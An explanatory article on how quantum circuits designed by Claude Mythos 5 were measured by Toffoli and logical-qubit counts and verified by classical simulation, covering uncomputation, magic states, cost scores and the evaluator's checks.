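# How Claude's quantum circuit gains were measured without quantum hardware

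## What did the study do, and what is a quantum resource estimate?

A quantum circuit is a list of elementary operations on quantum bits. It does for a quantum computer roughly what a program does for an ordinary one, but its size matters far more because quantum hardware is scarce and makes errors. Today's machines have only hundreds to thousands of quantum bits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). That is too few for many of the algorithms people hope to run on them, so much research goes into making circuits smaller.

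In October 2026, four researchers from Harvard University, the AI company Anthropic and the quantum-computing company QuEra published quantum circuits that the language model Claude Mythos 5 had designed. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny et al., 2026) reports that in seven of eight tasks, the new circuits need fewer quantum bits and fewer resource-intensive gates than the best earlier designs. The researchers made and checked these counts on ordinary computers, without running any of the circuits on a quantum computer.

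### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can also be in a superposition, which is a weighted combination of the two:

$$a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle, \qquad |a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1.$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ are complex numbers. A measurement gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$. A system of $n$ qubits has $2^n$ basis states, one for each string of $n$ 0s and 1s, and can be in a superposition of all of them.

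Each weight has a size and a phase (its sign or, more generally, its complex factor). The phase makes no difference to an immediate measurement, but it matters a great deal to any operations performed first. When two paths through a computation lead to the same string, their weights add if the phases agree and cancel if they are opposite. A good quantum algorithm uses this interference to make wrong answers cancel.

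A gate is an operation on one or a few qubits. The NOT gate flips a qubit. The controlled-NOT, or CNOT, flips a target qubit only when a control qubit is 1. The Hadamard gate turns a definite 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and a second Hadamard turns it back. A gate applied to a superposition acts on every basis state in it.

Most of this report concerns the Toffoli gate, which flips its target only when two controls are both 1:

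| Control A | Control B | Target before | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the target starts at 0, it ends up holding "A and B". Together with NOT and CNOT, this is enough to build addition, multiplication and any other function of bits. The gate is also its own inverse, so applying it twice returns the target to its starting value.

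### Why the arithmetic has to run backwards

Every step of a quantum circuit except measurement must be reversible, meaning that its output determines its input. An ordinary AND gate is not reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from the inputs 00, 01 or 10.

Gu and colleagues name two constraints on circuits that do arithmetic on qubits in superposition. First, the circuit must contain the gates for every branch in one fixed sequence. An ordinary program can check an intermediate value and skip the work it makes unnecessary, but in superposition there is no single value to check, so a branch that only a few inputs need adds gates to the computation for all of them. Second, the circuit cannot overwrite or discard its intermediate values. It has to clear them reversibly, which is called uncomputation.

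Suppose a circuit needs the AND of three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One Toffoli gate writes the AND of $a$ and $b$ to a scratch qubit, called an ancilla, that started at 0. A second takes the ancilla and $c$ as controls and writes the result to the answer qubit. The answer is now correct, and an ordinary program would stop here. The quantum circuit needs a third Toffoli gate, identical to the first, to set the ancilla back to 0, so one of its three Toffoli gates is used only for cleanup.

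Why not leave the mess where it is? Because it ruins the interference. Take a qubit in the state $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. A Hadamard gate turns this into 0 with certainty, since the two contributions to 1 have opposite signs and cancel. Now suppose that a CNOT has first copied the qubit's value into an ancilla. The pair is in the state

$$\frac{|00\rangle + |11\rangle}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and the two qubits are entangled: neither has a state of its own any more. Apply the same Hadamard to the original qubit, and a measurement of it gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The two contributions to 1 still have opposite signs, but one goes with an ancilla at 0 and the other with an ancilla at 1, so they no longer meet. If a second CNOT clears the ancilla before the Hadamard, the certain 0 comes back.

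Sometimes a circuit has to restore the input itself. *Uncomputation Using Qubricks*, a tutorial from the quantum-computing company PsiQuantum, gives the example of testing whether a bit string is symmetric, meaning that its first half equals its second half reversed. For the string 0110, CNOT gates replace the first bit with its comparison to the fourth, and the second with its comparison to the third (0 for equal, 1 for different). Both comparisons give 0, so a further gate flips an answer qubit to record "symmetric". But the register now reads 0010, and a later step may need the original string. Running the same CNOT gates again restores 0110. This pattern of computing a result, using it and then undoing the computation recurs throughout quantum arithmetic.

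It also creates the trade-off that circuit designers spend their effort on. Keeping a value in an ancilla for later use occupies a qubit. Clearing the ancilla early frees the qubit but takes gates, and the circuit may have to compute the value again later.

### Logical qubits and resource estimates

The qubits described so far are idealized and have no errors. A physical qubit is a real device, such as an atom or a superconducting circuit, that stores quantum information with errors. A logical qubit is encoded across many physical qubits to protect it from errors.

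The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the hardware and on how long the computation has to run. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) describes an experiment by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase that ran 12 logical qubits on 97 physical ones, about eight to one, though the experimenters did not establish that the whole computation was protected against faults. Long computations need far more physical qubits per logical qubit. One well-known design for factoring a 2048-bit number, the kind that protects much encrypted traffic, needs roughly 6,200 logical qubits and 20 million physical ones, or more than 3,000 physical qubits for each logical one, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*.

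Nobody has a machine of that size, so the figures come from a resource estimate, which is a calculation of what a circuit would need, made without running it on a quantum computer. Such estimates were standard practice long before language models were used to design circuits. *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017), for example, reports simulations of circuits on an ordinary computer for numbers of up to 521 bits. It gives the number of qubits and Toffoli gates each circuit needs, along with its Toffoli depth, the number of those gates that must run one after another.

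An estimate for a whole algorithm often starts from one component. In a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, that component is point addition, a rule for combining two points on a curve to get a third. The security of many digital signatures depends on how hard it is to undo long chains of these additions. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attack on 256-bit curves that requires 512 controlled point additions. Merging them 16 at a time leaves 32. Each merged addition uses an extra $3 \times 2^{16}$ Toffoli gates (about 197,000) to look up values in tables, and the attack needs 16 more qubits than the point addition does. The total gate count is 32 times the count for one merged addition, so removing one gate from the point addition removes 32 from the total.

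This is why a better component is worth having even though it does nothing useful alone.

### Who did the study, and on what

Andi Gu, of Harvard and Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program, led the work, and Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, mentored him. The other two authors are the Harvard physicists Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin. Lukin also lists QuEra as an affiliation. Two of the four authors had ties to Anthropic, whose model the study tested, so it matters that the team published its code and test rules along with the circuits.

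The preprint appeared on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own account a day later. The model, Claude Mythos 5, dates from June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and its executive summary describes them as two configurations of one language model, with Fable 5 for general use.

The eight tasks span numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. All are components of larger algorithms. They include:

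- fixed-point arithmetic, which is calculation with a set number of digits after the point;
- syndrome decoders, which infer from a pattern of failed checks which errors produced it (decoding is a building block of some quantum optimization algorithms);
- prime-field modular inversion, which finds reciprocals in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number;
- elliptic-curve point addition, which uses modular inversion and shares a task with it in the published code.

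Gu and colleagues explain that earlier automated tools for shrinking quantum circuits typically stay correct by applying only rewrites known to preserve what a circuit computes, so they explore variations on an existing design. A language model can propose an entirely different algorithm, but that algorithm may be wrong, so the search needs a way to check it.

### The search loop

In a news report from Taiwan, 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, sets out how the procedure worked:

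1. The researchers gave Claude a written specification of the task in plain language. The published task files set out the inputs, the right answers, the precision and the conditions for failure.
2. Claude wrote a program in the language Python. The program's output was a circuit, an ordered list of gates.
3. A separate program, the evaluator, tested the circuit. It checked the answers, the phases and whether the scratch qubits were back at zero, and it counted resources.
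4. The evaluator returned any errors along with a score, and Claude revised the design.

The search then repeated. It followed several approaches at once and kept the promising candidates to build on in later rounds, which is why Gu and colleagues call their framework evolutionary.

The score was the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the largest number of qubits in use at once, and lower was better. Halving either number halves the score. Doubling the gates to use a tenth fewer qubits raises the score by 80%.

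Gu and colleagues call the evaluator "independent", meaning that the checking program was separate from the model that proposed the circuits. The research team itself supplied both the rules and the verdicts, although anyone can now rerun the tests.

Anthropic says Claude was "working largely on its own". In the elliptic-curve run, which lasted about 53 hours, people wrote the opening instructions and occasionally asked Claude to widen the range of directions it was exploring, according to 林, who relies on the company's account. The phrase therefore seems fair as a description of the design work, but it would be a poor description of the whole study, because people chose the eight problems, defined what would pass as a correct circuit and picked the quantity to minimise. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the right quantity depends on the hardware and the application, and a different one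 could have favoured different circuits.

### What came out

In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuits use significantly fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best published designs. In the eighth, modular inversion, the search found a new reversible architecture with a better trade-off between gates and qubits. All of these results are resource estimates, and the qubits they count are logical qubits.

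Reversibility matters most visibly in the eighth result. The inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. In 2019, Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published a fast classical method for finding inverses of large numbers through a long series of small rounds, or "divsteps". Each round's operation depends on the current numbers, which makes it awkward to reverse. A simpler rule shows why. If even numbers are halved, and odd numbers have 1 added before being halved, both 5 and 6 become 3. Reversing that step requires a note of which branch the calculation took. Storing one such note per round, over hundreds of rounds, would take hundreds of qubits.

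Gu and colleagues describe divsteps as previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic. The new architecture gets around part of the difficulty by working out some earlier branches from the numbers that remain instead of storing them all. Working them out also takes gates, so the design recovers the branches that need few gates and stores the rest. Changing which branches are stored gives a family of circuits, some using fewer qubits and others fewer gates.

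One circuit from this task performs a complete 256-bit point addition, including clean-up, with 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and at most 935 logical qubits at once. Other designs use fewer gates but more qubits, or the reverse, so the published task files give no single baseline for point addition and no overall factor of improvement.

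## What do the Toffoli count and the qubit count measure?

The Toffoli count is the number of Toffoli gates in a circuit, and it stands in for the work an error-corrected machine would have to do. The peak qubit count is the largest number of logical qubits in use at once, and it stands in for memory. Neither number includes NOT, CNOT and Hadamard gates, although a large arithmetic circuit can contain millions of them. They are left out because of how error correction changes the resources each type of gate needs.

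### Clifford gates and the errors they spread

An error-corrected machine repeatedly checks whether groups of the physical qubits behind each logical qubit still satisfy the rules of the error-correcting code. An ordinary computer uses the failed checks to work out which errors have probably occurred. It has to consider only bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, phase flips, which reverse the sign of the 1 part of the qubit's state, and combinations of the two. Physicists call these Pauli errors.

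Suppose a bit flip hits the control qubit just before a CNOT gate. The error spreads to the target, which now flips when it should not, or stays put when it should flip. The result is the same as if the CNOT had worked correctly and bit flips had then hit both qubits, so the computer can add the extra flip to its records and continue.

Clifford gates are the gates that always turn Pauli errors into Pauli errors. They include NOT, CNOT and Hadamard, as well as two gates that change only phases. The S gate multiplies the weight of 1 by $i$, and the CZ gate reverses the sign when both of its qubits are 1.

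The Toffoli gate is not a Clifford gate. A bit flip on control A just before a Toffoli has the same effect as a correct Toffoli followed by a bit flip on A and an unwanted CNOT from control B to the target. Whether that CNOT changes anything depends on B, which may be in superposition, so no list of flips can describe the resulting error.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) is a paper about an open competition to shrink an elliptic-curve circuit. It explains that Clifford gates take comparatively few resources in many machine designs based on the surface code, a leading error-correcting code. Non-Clifford gates take far more, but a useful machine needs them. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that starts from a basis state and contains only Clifford gates and measurements, so such a circuit offers no great speed-up. No error-correcting code can implement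 a complete set of gates by the safest method, which is to act on the physical qubits separately so that errors cannot spread within the code.

### What a magic state is

The usual way round this is to prepare a special state in advance, test it, and use it up to perform the gate. The simplest case is the T gate, which multiplies the weight of 1 by $\omega = e^{i\pi/4}$, half the angle of an S gate. The machine prepares an extra logical qubit in the state

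$$|T\rangle = \frac{|0\rangle + \omega|1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which is called a magic state. Take a data qubit in the state $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$, and apply a CNOT with the data qubit as control and the magic qubit as target. With the data qubit written first, the pair is now in the state

$$\frac{(a|0\rangle + \omega b|1\rangle)|0\rangle + (\omega a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)|1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

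The machine then measures the magic qubit. If the result is 0, the data qubit is in the state $a|0\rangle + \omega b|1\rangle$, which is what a T gate produces. If the result is 1, the phase is off by a quarter turn, and an S gate corrects it (up to an overall factor that has no effect). The data qubit has gone through only Clifford gates. The measurement destroys the magic state, so the next T gate needs a new one.

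The standard exact construction of a Toffoli gate uses seven T gates, a figure that appears in both Long and colleagues and *Normal-Form Characterization of Adaptivity and Entanglement in Pauli-Based Computation* (2026). Constructions that include a measurement need only four. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues use this four-to-one ratio, counting a T gate as a quarter of a Toffoli, in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), a Google paper that sets circuit-design problems for a public competition.

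A machine can also prepare a three-qubit magic state, $|CCZ\rangle$, and consume one for each Toffoli gate. The title of *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation* indicates that one such state can be converted into two T states. At that rate, a Toffoli gate is equivalent to only two T gates.

The number of T states depends on how each Toffoli gate is built, as well as on the circuit. The same point addition, with 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, would need about 28 million T states at seven per Toffoli and 16 million at four. Counting Toffoli gates avoids this ambiguity.

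### The falling price of a magic state

For years, distillation was the standard way to make good magic states. *A Resource Comparison of Logical T-State Preparation* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the machine runs several noisy states through a checking circuit made of Clifford gates and discards the run unless the checks pass. Making each good state uses up several noisy ones, which is a large part of why researchers came to regard non-Clifford gates as the most resource-intensive part of a computation.

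Gidney, Shutty and Jones (2024), in *Magic state cultivation*, proposed growing a single state instead. The machine prepares a T state in a small code and checks it repeatedly, keeping it only if every check passes. It then enlarges the code to protect the state. By their estimate, this takes about as many physical gates as a CNOT between logical qubits of the same reliability, and about a tenth as many qubit-rounds (qubits multiplied by rounds of error checking) as earlier methods. If one physical operation in a thousand has an error, the finished state's error rate could be as low as two in a billion. *The limits of magic-state cultivation* (2026) still ranks the method among the known methods that need the fewest resources.

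A real machine may need more qubits and time than simulations have suggested. In earlier simulations, researchers used a perfect measurement of each finished state to help decide which states to keep. A real computation cannot do that, because the measurement would destroy the state. Mehta, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The practical cost of magic state cultivation*, repeated the simulations using only the information a machine would have when making that decision. For one design, the combined requirement for qubits and time rose by 10% when the target was one error in ten million states, but by a factor of 3.7 when it was one in a billion. For another design, with a looser target, it rose about fivefold.

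The stricter target matters for circuits of the size Claude designed. At four T states per Toffoli, one run of the point addition uses 16 million T states. Each run would contain an average of 1.6 faulty states at an error rate of one in ten million, compared with 0.016 at one in a billion.

Cultivation reduces the resources a Toffoli gate needs relative to a CNOT. If a T state takes about as many resources as a logical CNOT, a Toffoli built from four T states takes as many as several CNOTs. If each T state took ten times as many, the Toffoli would take as many as around forty CNOTs. With the lower estimate, a redesign that removes one Toffoli but adds twenty CNOTs could make the circuit worse while improving its Toffoli count. The corrections from Mehta and colleagues raise the estimate part of the way back up. Toffoli gates still seem to need more resources than Clifford gates, but ignoring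 Clifford gates was a better approximation when distillation was the only option.

The resources needed for a Toffoli gate could change again. Quantinuum's *A New State in Quantum Computing* (2026) describes an experiment on gates protected by the topology of an exotic state of matter, an approach that could reduce the need for distillation.

### What goes into the count

In an arithmetic circuit, the Toffoli count is essentially the number of ANDs. Copying a bit onto a fresh qubit takes only a CNOT, and so does exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when two bits differ. An AND takes one Toffoli gate, and so does an OR, which is an AND with its inputs and output inverted. A calculation made entirely of XORs therefore uses no Toffoli gates, however long it is, while multiplication uses many.

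Branches make the Toffoli count higher than a programmer would expect. Suppose a program takes a short path with 10 ANDs on 99% of inputs and a long path with 1,000 ANDs on the rest. An ordinary processor performs about 20 ANDs on average. A quantum circuit has to contain both paths, so it performs at least 1,010 Toffoli gates on every input, plus any needed to select the right result.

Loops have the same problem. Some methods for finding a modular inverse finish sooner on some inputs than on others, but the circuit has to include the same number of rounds for every input. Gu and colleagues point out that if a task permits a small rate of errors, the designer can sometimes leave out parts of the circuit that only rare inputs need.

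Some gates in a circuit run only if an earlier measurement gave 1. The measurement result is an ordinary bit, so the control computer can read it and skip the gate when the bit is 0. Long and colleagues therefore report the average number of Toffoli gates executed. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a Toffoli gate that runs only on a 1 adds half a gate to their total, but a full gate to a count of every Toffoli gate written in the circuit. A comparison between two designs is sound only if both use the same counting convention.

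Rotations by arbitrary angles need a convention too. A machine approximates each rotation with a string of Clifford and T gates, and Khattar and colleagues price the finer ones at

$$0.56\log_2(1/\epsilon) + 5.3 \text{ T gates},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed in each. Their reference circuit for calculating inverse square roots has 7,735 Toffoli gates, one T gate and 37 rotations, and they count all this as equivalent to 7,988 Toffoli gates. Each rotation works out at about 27 T gates, or nearly seven Toffolis. The rotations are only about 3% of the total in this case, but a plain Toffoli count would miss them entirely.

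### Clearing a value by measurement

The AND of three bits in the earlier example took three Toffoli gates, one of them only to clear the ancilla. *Quantum Arithmetic Circuits in Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) gives the general rule that clearing values by running the computation backwards doubles both the number of gates and the depth. Measurement can often clear them with fewer gates.

Suppose the ancilla holds the AND of $a$ and $b$. A Hadamard gate turns it into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, with a sign that depends on the old value:

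$$|a,b\rangle|a \wedge b\rangle \;\rightarrow\; |a,b\rangle\,\frac{|0\rangle + (-1)^{a \wedge b}|1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The machine now measures the ancilla. Both results are equally likely whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so the measurement reveals nothing about them and their superposition survives. If the result is 0, the ancilla is clear and nothing more is needed. If it is 1, every branch in which $a$ and $b$ are both 1 has picked up a minus sign. The machine resets the ancilla to 0 and applies a CZ gate to $a$ and $b$, which reverses the sign on exactly those branches.

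CZ is a Clifford gate, so the clean-up takes no Toffoli gates, and the AND of three bits takes two Toffolis instead of three.

The method saves gates only when the leftover sign is easy to correct, as Khattar and colleagues note. If the ancilla held the AND of three bits, the correction would be a sign flip that depends on three qubits, a gate called CCZ. A CCZ is a Toffoli with a Hadamard on either side of the target, and it requires the same resources as a Toffoli. The machine would need it after half the measurements, so clearing the value would take half a Toffoli on average. A circuit that omits the correction still produces the right output bits but with some wrong signs, so the evaluator has to check the signs separately.

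### A three-bit adder, both ways

Adding two three-bit numbers is enough to show the difference. Call them $a_2a_1a_0$ and $b_2b_1b_0$. The circuit replaces $b$ with the sum and puts the sum's fourth bit on an extra qubit, $z$. As in addition on paper, it works from the right and carries. The carry out of a column is 1 when at least two of the column's three bits are 1. For bits $x$ and $y$ and an incoming carry $c$, that is

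$$\text{carry} = c \oplus \big[(x \oplus c) \wedge (y \oplus c)\big],$$

where $\oplus$ means XOR. The formula contains a single AND, so each carry takes one Toffoli gate.

The table traces the addition 3 + 6, or 011 + 110 in binary. "Clearing by gates" means running the Toffoli again, and "clearing by measurement" means using the method just described.

| Step | Value | Toffolis so far, clearing by gates | Toffolis so far, clearing by measurement | Qubits in use after the step |
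|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with $a$, $b$ and $z$ | 011, 110, 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Compute the carry $c_1$ from $a_0$ and $b_0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Compute the carry $c_2$ from $a_1$, $b_1$ and $c_1$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Write the last carry to $z$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Write the sum bit to $b_2$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Clear $c_2$ | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Write the sum bit to $b_1$ | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Clear $c_1$ | 0 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
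| Write the sum bit to $b_0$ | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Reading $z$ and then $b$ gives 1001, which is 9. The sum bits need only CNOTs. The circuit must clear $c_2$ before writing the new value of $b_1$, because clearing $c_2$ requires the old value. To clear $c_2$ by measurement, the circuit first uses a CNOT to remove the separate $c$ term in the formula, which leaves a plain AND.

For two three-bit numbers, measurement cuts the Toffoli count from five to three, while the peak stays at nine qubits. For two $n$-bit numbers, it cuts the count from $2n-1$ to $n$, and the peak stays at $3n$ qubits. At 256 bits, the count falls from 511 to 256, with a peak of 768 qubits.

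The adder can also lower its peak qubit count by using more Toffoli gates. Instead of storing the carry $c_2$ in its own qubit, the circuit can write it reversibly over $a_1$ and restore $a_1$ later. This saves one qubit, but restoring $a_1$ takes a Toffoli gate. The measurement trick cannot replace that gate, because it leaves a qubit at 0 and $a_1$ has to hold its input bit again. With measurement still clearing $c_1$, the adder now uses four Toffoli gates and eight qubits. A 256-bit adder that treats all its later carries this way uses 510 Toffoli gates and 514 qubits, which is 254 fewer qubits but about twice as many gates.

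### Storing a value or computing it again

The peak qubit count depends only on the moment when the circuit uses the most qubits. If a circuit needs 100 scratch qubits for one step, clears them, and needs 100 for the next step, it can use the same 100 for both. Saving ten qubits when the circuit is using fewer than its maximum doesn't lower the peak.

Designers therefore try to avoid holding short-lived values when the circuit is using the most qubits. Long and colleagues describe a common pattern for tables of precomputed numbers, in which the circuit loads an entry, uses it and immediately clears it. Khattar and colleagues explain that in simulations of interacting electrons, the circuit handles one pair of particles at a time and clears the result before starting the next, which takes fewer ancillas than holding all the results at once.

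Values that the circuit needs again later present a harder choice. Consider a calculation in four steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. Only the fourth result matters in the end. Suppose that the input fills 50 qubits, each result fills 100, and doing or undoing a step takes 1,000 Toffoli gates. Two possible schedules are:

- **Store everything.** The circuit computes results 1 to 4, then clears 3, 2 and 1. That is seven operations, or 7,000 Toffoli gates, and at the peak the input and four results fill 450 qubits.
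- **Recompute.** The circuit computes results 1 and 2, clears 1, computes 3 and 4, and clears 3. Result 2 is still there, and clearing it requires result 1, so the circuit computes 1 again, clears 2 and finally clears 1. That is nine operations, or 9,000 Toffoli gates, but at most three results exist at once, so the peak is 350 qubits.

Thousands of values that depend on one another can be scheduled in an enormous number of ways. Long and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating the smallest number of qubits is PSPACE-hard in general, including when measurement is allowed, so the problem is thought to have no efficient solution. Guaranteeing the best design is therefore unrealistic for large circuits, which leaves plenty of room for a search that keeps whatever improvements it finds.

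### The combined cost

Claude's search ranked designs by their combined cost, the Toffoli count multiplied by the peak qubit count. The two schedules for the four-step calculation tie on this score:

$$7{,}000 \times 450 = 9{,}000 \times 350 = 3{,}150{,}000.$$

The two schedules still suit different machines. A machine with 400 logical qubits can run only the schedule that recomputes, while one with 500 can run either. If the supply of magic states limits the larger machine's speed, the schedule that stores everything finishes in seven-ninths of the time the other takes.

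The product of the two counts is a rough version of spacetime volume, the number of qubits multiplied by the time for which the machine needs them. The Toffoli count stands in for time, on the assumption that non-Clifford gates determine how long the circuit takes to run. The product can overstate the volume because it uses the peak number of qubits for the whole run, even if the circuit reaches that peak only briefly.

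The ECDSA.Fail competition also scores entries by multiplying the qubit count by the Toffoli count, using the average number of Toffoli gates executed. Its task is point addition on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. In late July 2026 the best entry had 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 Toffoli gates, for a score of about 1.50 billion. A later entry lowered the score to 1.26 billion by using 27% fewer Toffoli gates, but it needed 170 more qubits, which makes it a worse choice for anyone short of qubits. The organisers also rank entries separately by qubit count alone, and one entry in that ranking used only 813.

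### What the score leaves out

The combined cost excludes Clifford gates and layout (where the qubits sit and how far the machine has to move information between them). Other AI searches try to improve these. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) describes agents, also built on Claude models, that look for better ways to route qubits with SWAP gates (which exchange the values of two qubits) and to build circuits out of CNOTs. Even a large improvement of that kind would not change the Toffoli count.

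The weights are also very different on a machine without error correction, where a T gate needs no magic state and two-qubit gates are a major source of errors. *Context-Verified, Error-Budget-Aware Decomposition Selection for Toffoli Networks* (2026), which includes tests on an IBM processor, counts two-qubit gates and counts an ordinary Toffoli as six. A circuit that saved one Toffoli by adding ten CNOTs would improve the combined cost but increase the two-qubit gate count by four.

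The score also leaves out depth. Suppose two circuits use 1,000 Toffoli gates and the same number of qubits, but one must run its gates in sequence while the other can run ten at a time. They get the same score, although the parallel circuit could finish in about a tenth of the time on a machine that can supply enough magic states at once. In the three-bit adder, each carry depends on the one before, so the three Toffoli gates run in sequence however many magic states are available. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with LLMs under a Structured Guideline*, treat Toffoli depth as a separate measure from the Toffoli and qubit counts when they estimate the resources needed to attack a cipher. So does *Quantum Arithmetic Circuits in Public-Key Cryptography*.

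Long and colleagues say that the product of the two counts is not an estimate of physical resources, since it also omits memory access and error-correction overhead. They use it because it captures the main trade-off between memory and work and is easy to calculate under fixed rules. That is a strong argument when a search may test thousands of designs, because a score that required a full machine layout each time would be far slower to compute and would tie the result to one guess about future hardware.

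Researchers can also use Toffoli counts to compare designs published years apart, because a better way of preparing magic states changes how long a circuit takes to run but not how many Toffoli gates it contains. This has made such counts a common measure well beyond work with language models. For example, *Sparse quantum state preparation with improved Toffoli cost* (Rupprecht and Wölk, 2026) presents a method for preparing a superposition of $s$ chosen basis states. The main step needs about $2s$ Toffoli gates in the worst case, an improvement by a factor of roughly $\log(s)/2$. Gate counts also appear in theoretical limits. *Quantum state preparation with optimal T-count* (2026) establishes how the smallest possible number of T gates grows with the size of a state and the precision required, provided that the circuit may use ancillas.

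林 reports that Gu and colleagues let the choice of score depend on the hardware and the application. In seven of the eight tasks, both the Toffoli count and the qubit count fell, so any score that depends only on those two counts and improves when either falls would rank the new circuits ahead of the old ones. Differences in depth or layout, or a large increase in Clifford gates, could still reverse the order on a particular machine. In modular inversion, the family of designs trades gates for qubits, so which circuit is best depends on the score.

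## How can an ordinary computer check circuits this large?

Claude's point-addition circuit has 935 qubits at its peak and four million Toffoli gates, and the evaluator had to test one candidate after another during the search. A general state of 935 qubits has $2^{935}$ weights, one for each basis state. That is about $3 \times 10^{281}$ numbers, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Even a 40-qubit state has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up about 18 terabytes at 16 bytes each, and every extra qubit doubles the total. Khattar and colleagues put the limit for checking an arbitrary circuit on an ordinary computer at roughly 40 qubits.

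An ordinary computer could check these circuits because they use only operations that turn each basis state into a single basis state. For any one input, the evaluator therefore has to track only a string of bits and a sign.

### Gates that keep a single string

If three qubits start as 110, a Toffoli gate changes the string to 111, and a CNOT from the first qubit to the second then changes it to 101. However many such gates follow, the state is still a single string. A Hadamard gate would turn it into a superposition of two strings, a Hadamard on another qubit would make four, and Hadamards on 50 qubits would make about $10^{15}$.

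Khattar and colleagues use the name "kickmix" for circuits that avoid this growth. Fu and Shang (2026), in *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation*, report that Gu and colleagues wrote Claude's circuits in the kickmix model. Google's software package of the same name has these instructions:

| Type | Instructions | Effect on the stored string and phase |
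|---|---|---|
| Reversible logic | X (NOT), CX (CNOT), CCX (Toffoli), SWAP | Changes the bits |
| Phase gates | Z, CZ, CCZ, Z_POW, NEG | Leaves the bits alone and changes the phase if all the controls are 1 |
| Measurement and reset | HMR, R | Sets a qubit to 0 and may reverse the sign |
| Classical bit operations | Set to 0, set to 1, invert | Changes an ordinary bit, such as a stored measurement result |

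Any of these can depend on an earlier measurement result. Z_POW changes the phase by an arbitrary angle, so Google's simulator stores the phase as a 128-bit number. The evaluator for Claude's circuits tracks the bits and a plus or minus sign, according to 林, who cites the public code's documentation.

HMR is the measurement, described earlier, that clears an ancilla. It contains a Hadamard gate, but a measurement follows immediately and leaves a single string again. Both results are equally likely, so the simulator can pick one at random. If the qubit was 1 and the result is 1, the simulator reverses the sign. Then it sets the qubit to 0.

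The time for one test grows in proportion to the number of gates, instead of doubling with each added qubit. Google's simulator also runs 64 to 512 tests at once. It packs one qubit's value from each of these tests into a single block of processor memory, so one AND and one XOR carry out a Toffoli gate in all of them. On a single processor core, it ran a circuit of 86 million gates on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds.

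### From single strings to superpositions

A quantum computer would run these circuits on superpositions, which the evaluator does not test. Its tests are still informative because quantum gates are linear, which means a gate acts on each term of a superposition separately and leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose the task is to compute a function $f(x)$ and write it to an empty register. Let $C$ be the circuit, and write the input first, the output second and the ancillas last. The evaluator tests whether

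$$C|x\rangle|0\rangle|0\rangle = |x\rangle|f(x)\rangle|0\rangle.$$

If this holds for every string $x$, then for any choice of weights $\alpha_x$

$$C\sum_x \alpha_x|x\rangle|0\rangle|0\rangle = \sum_x \alpha_x\, C|x\rangle|0\rangle|0\rangle = \sum_x \alpha_x|x\rangle|f(x)\rangle|0\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is exactly the state the larger algorithm needs. The ancillas are 0 in every term, so they are not entangled with anything.

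The argument also covers inputs entangled with qubits outside the circuit. Each $|x\rangle$ then comes with some outside state $|\phi_x\rangle$, which the circuit doesn't touch, and the sum works out the same way. This matters for a component such as point addition, which runs in the middle of a longer computation.

Now suppose the circuit has faults. On a given input it may write a wrong value $\tilde f(x)$, pick up a sign $s(x)$, or leave a value $g(x)$ in the ancillas. The final state is then

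$$\sum_x \alpha_x\, s(x)\,|x\rangle|\tilde f(x)\rangle|g(x)\rangle.$$

The evaluator has a check for each of these faults, and a circuit has to pass all of them on the same run.

A circuit with $m$ measurements has $2^m$ possible records of results, and the sign can depend on the record. If the final string and sign are right for every input and every record, the final superposition is the same whichever results come up. In each test, the simulator draws one record at random.

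A computer can test a small circuit on every input, but a 256-bit point addition has far too many inputs for that, so the evaluator tests a random sample and allows a few failures.

### What each check catches

The output check compares the final bits with the right answer. Google's version also compares the input register with what it should hold at the end. In the symmetry test described earlier, a circuit would fail if it correctly reported that 0110 is symmetric but left 0010 in the input register.

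The ancilla check requires every scratch qubit to end at 0. Without it, a designer could omit all the uncomputation and still get every answer right, but the leftover entanglement would ruin interference.

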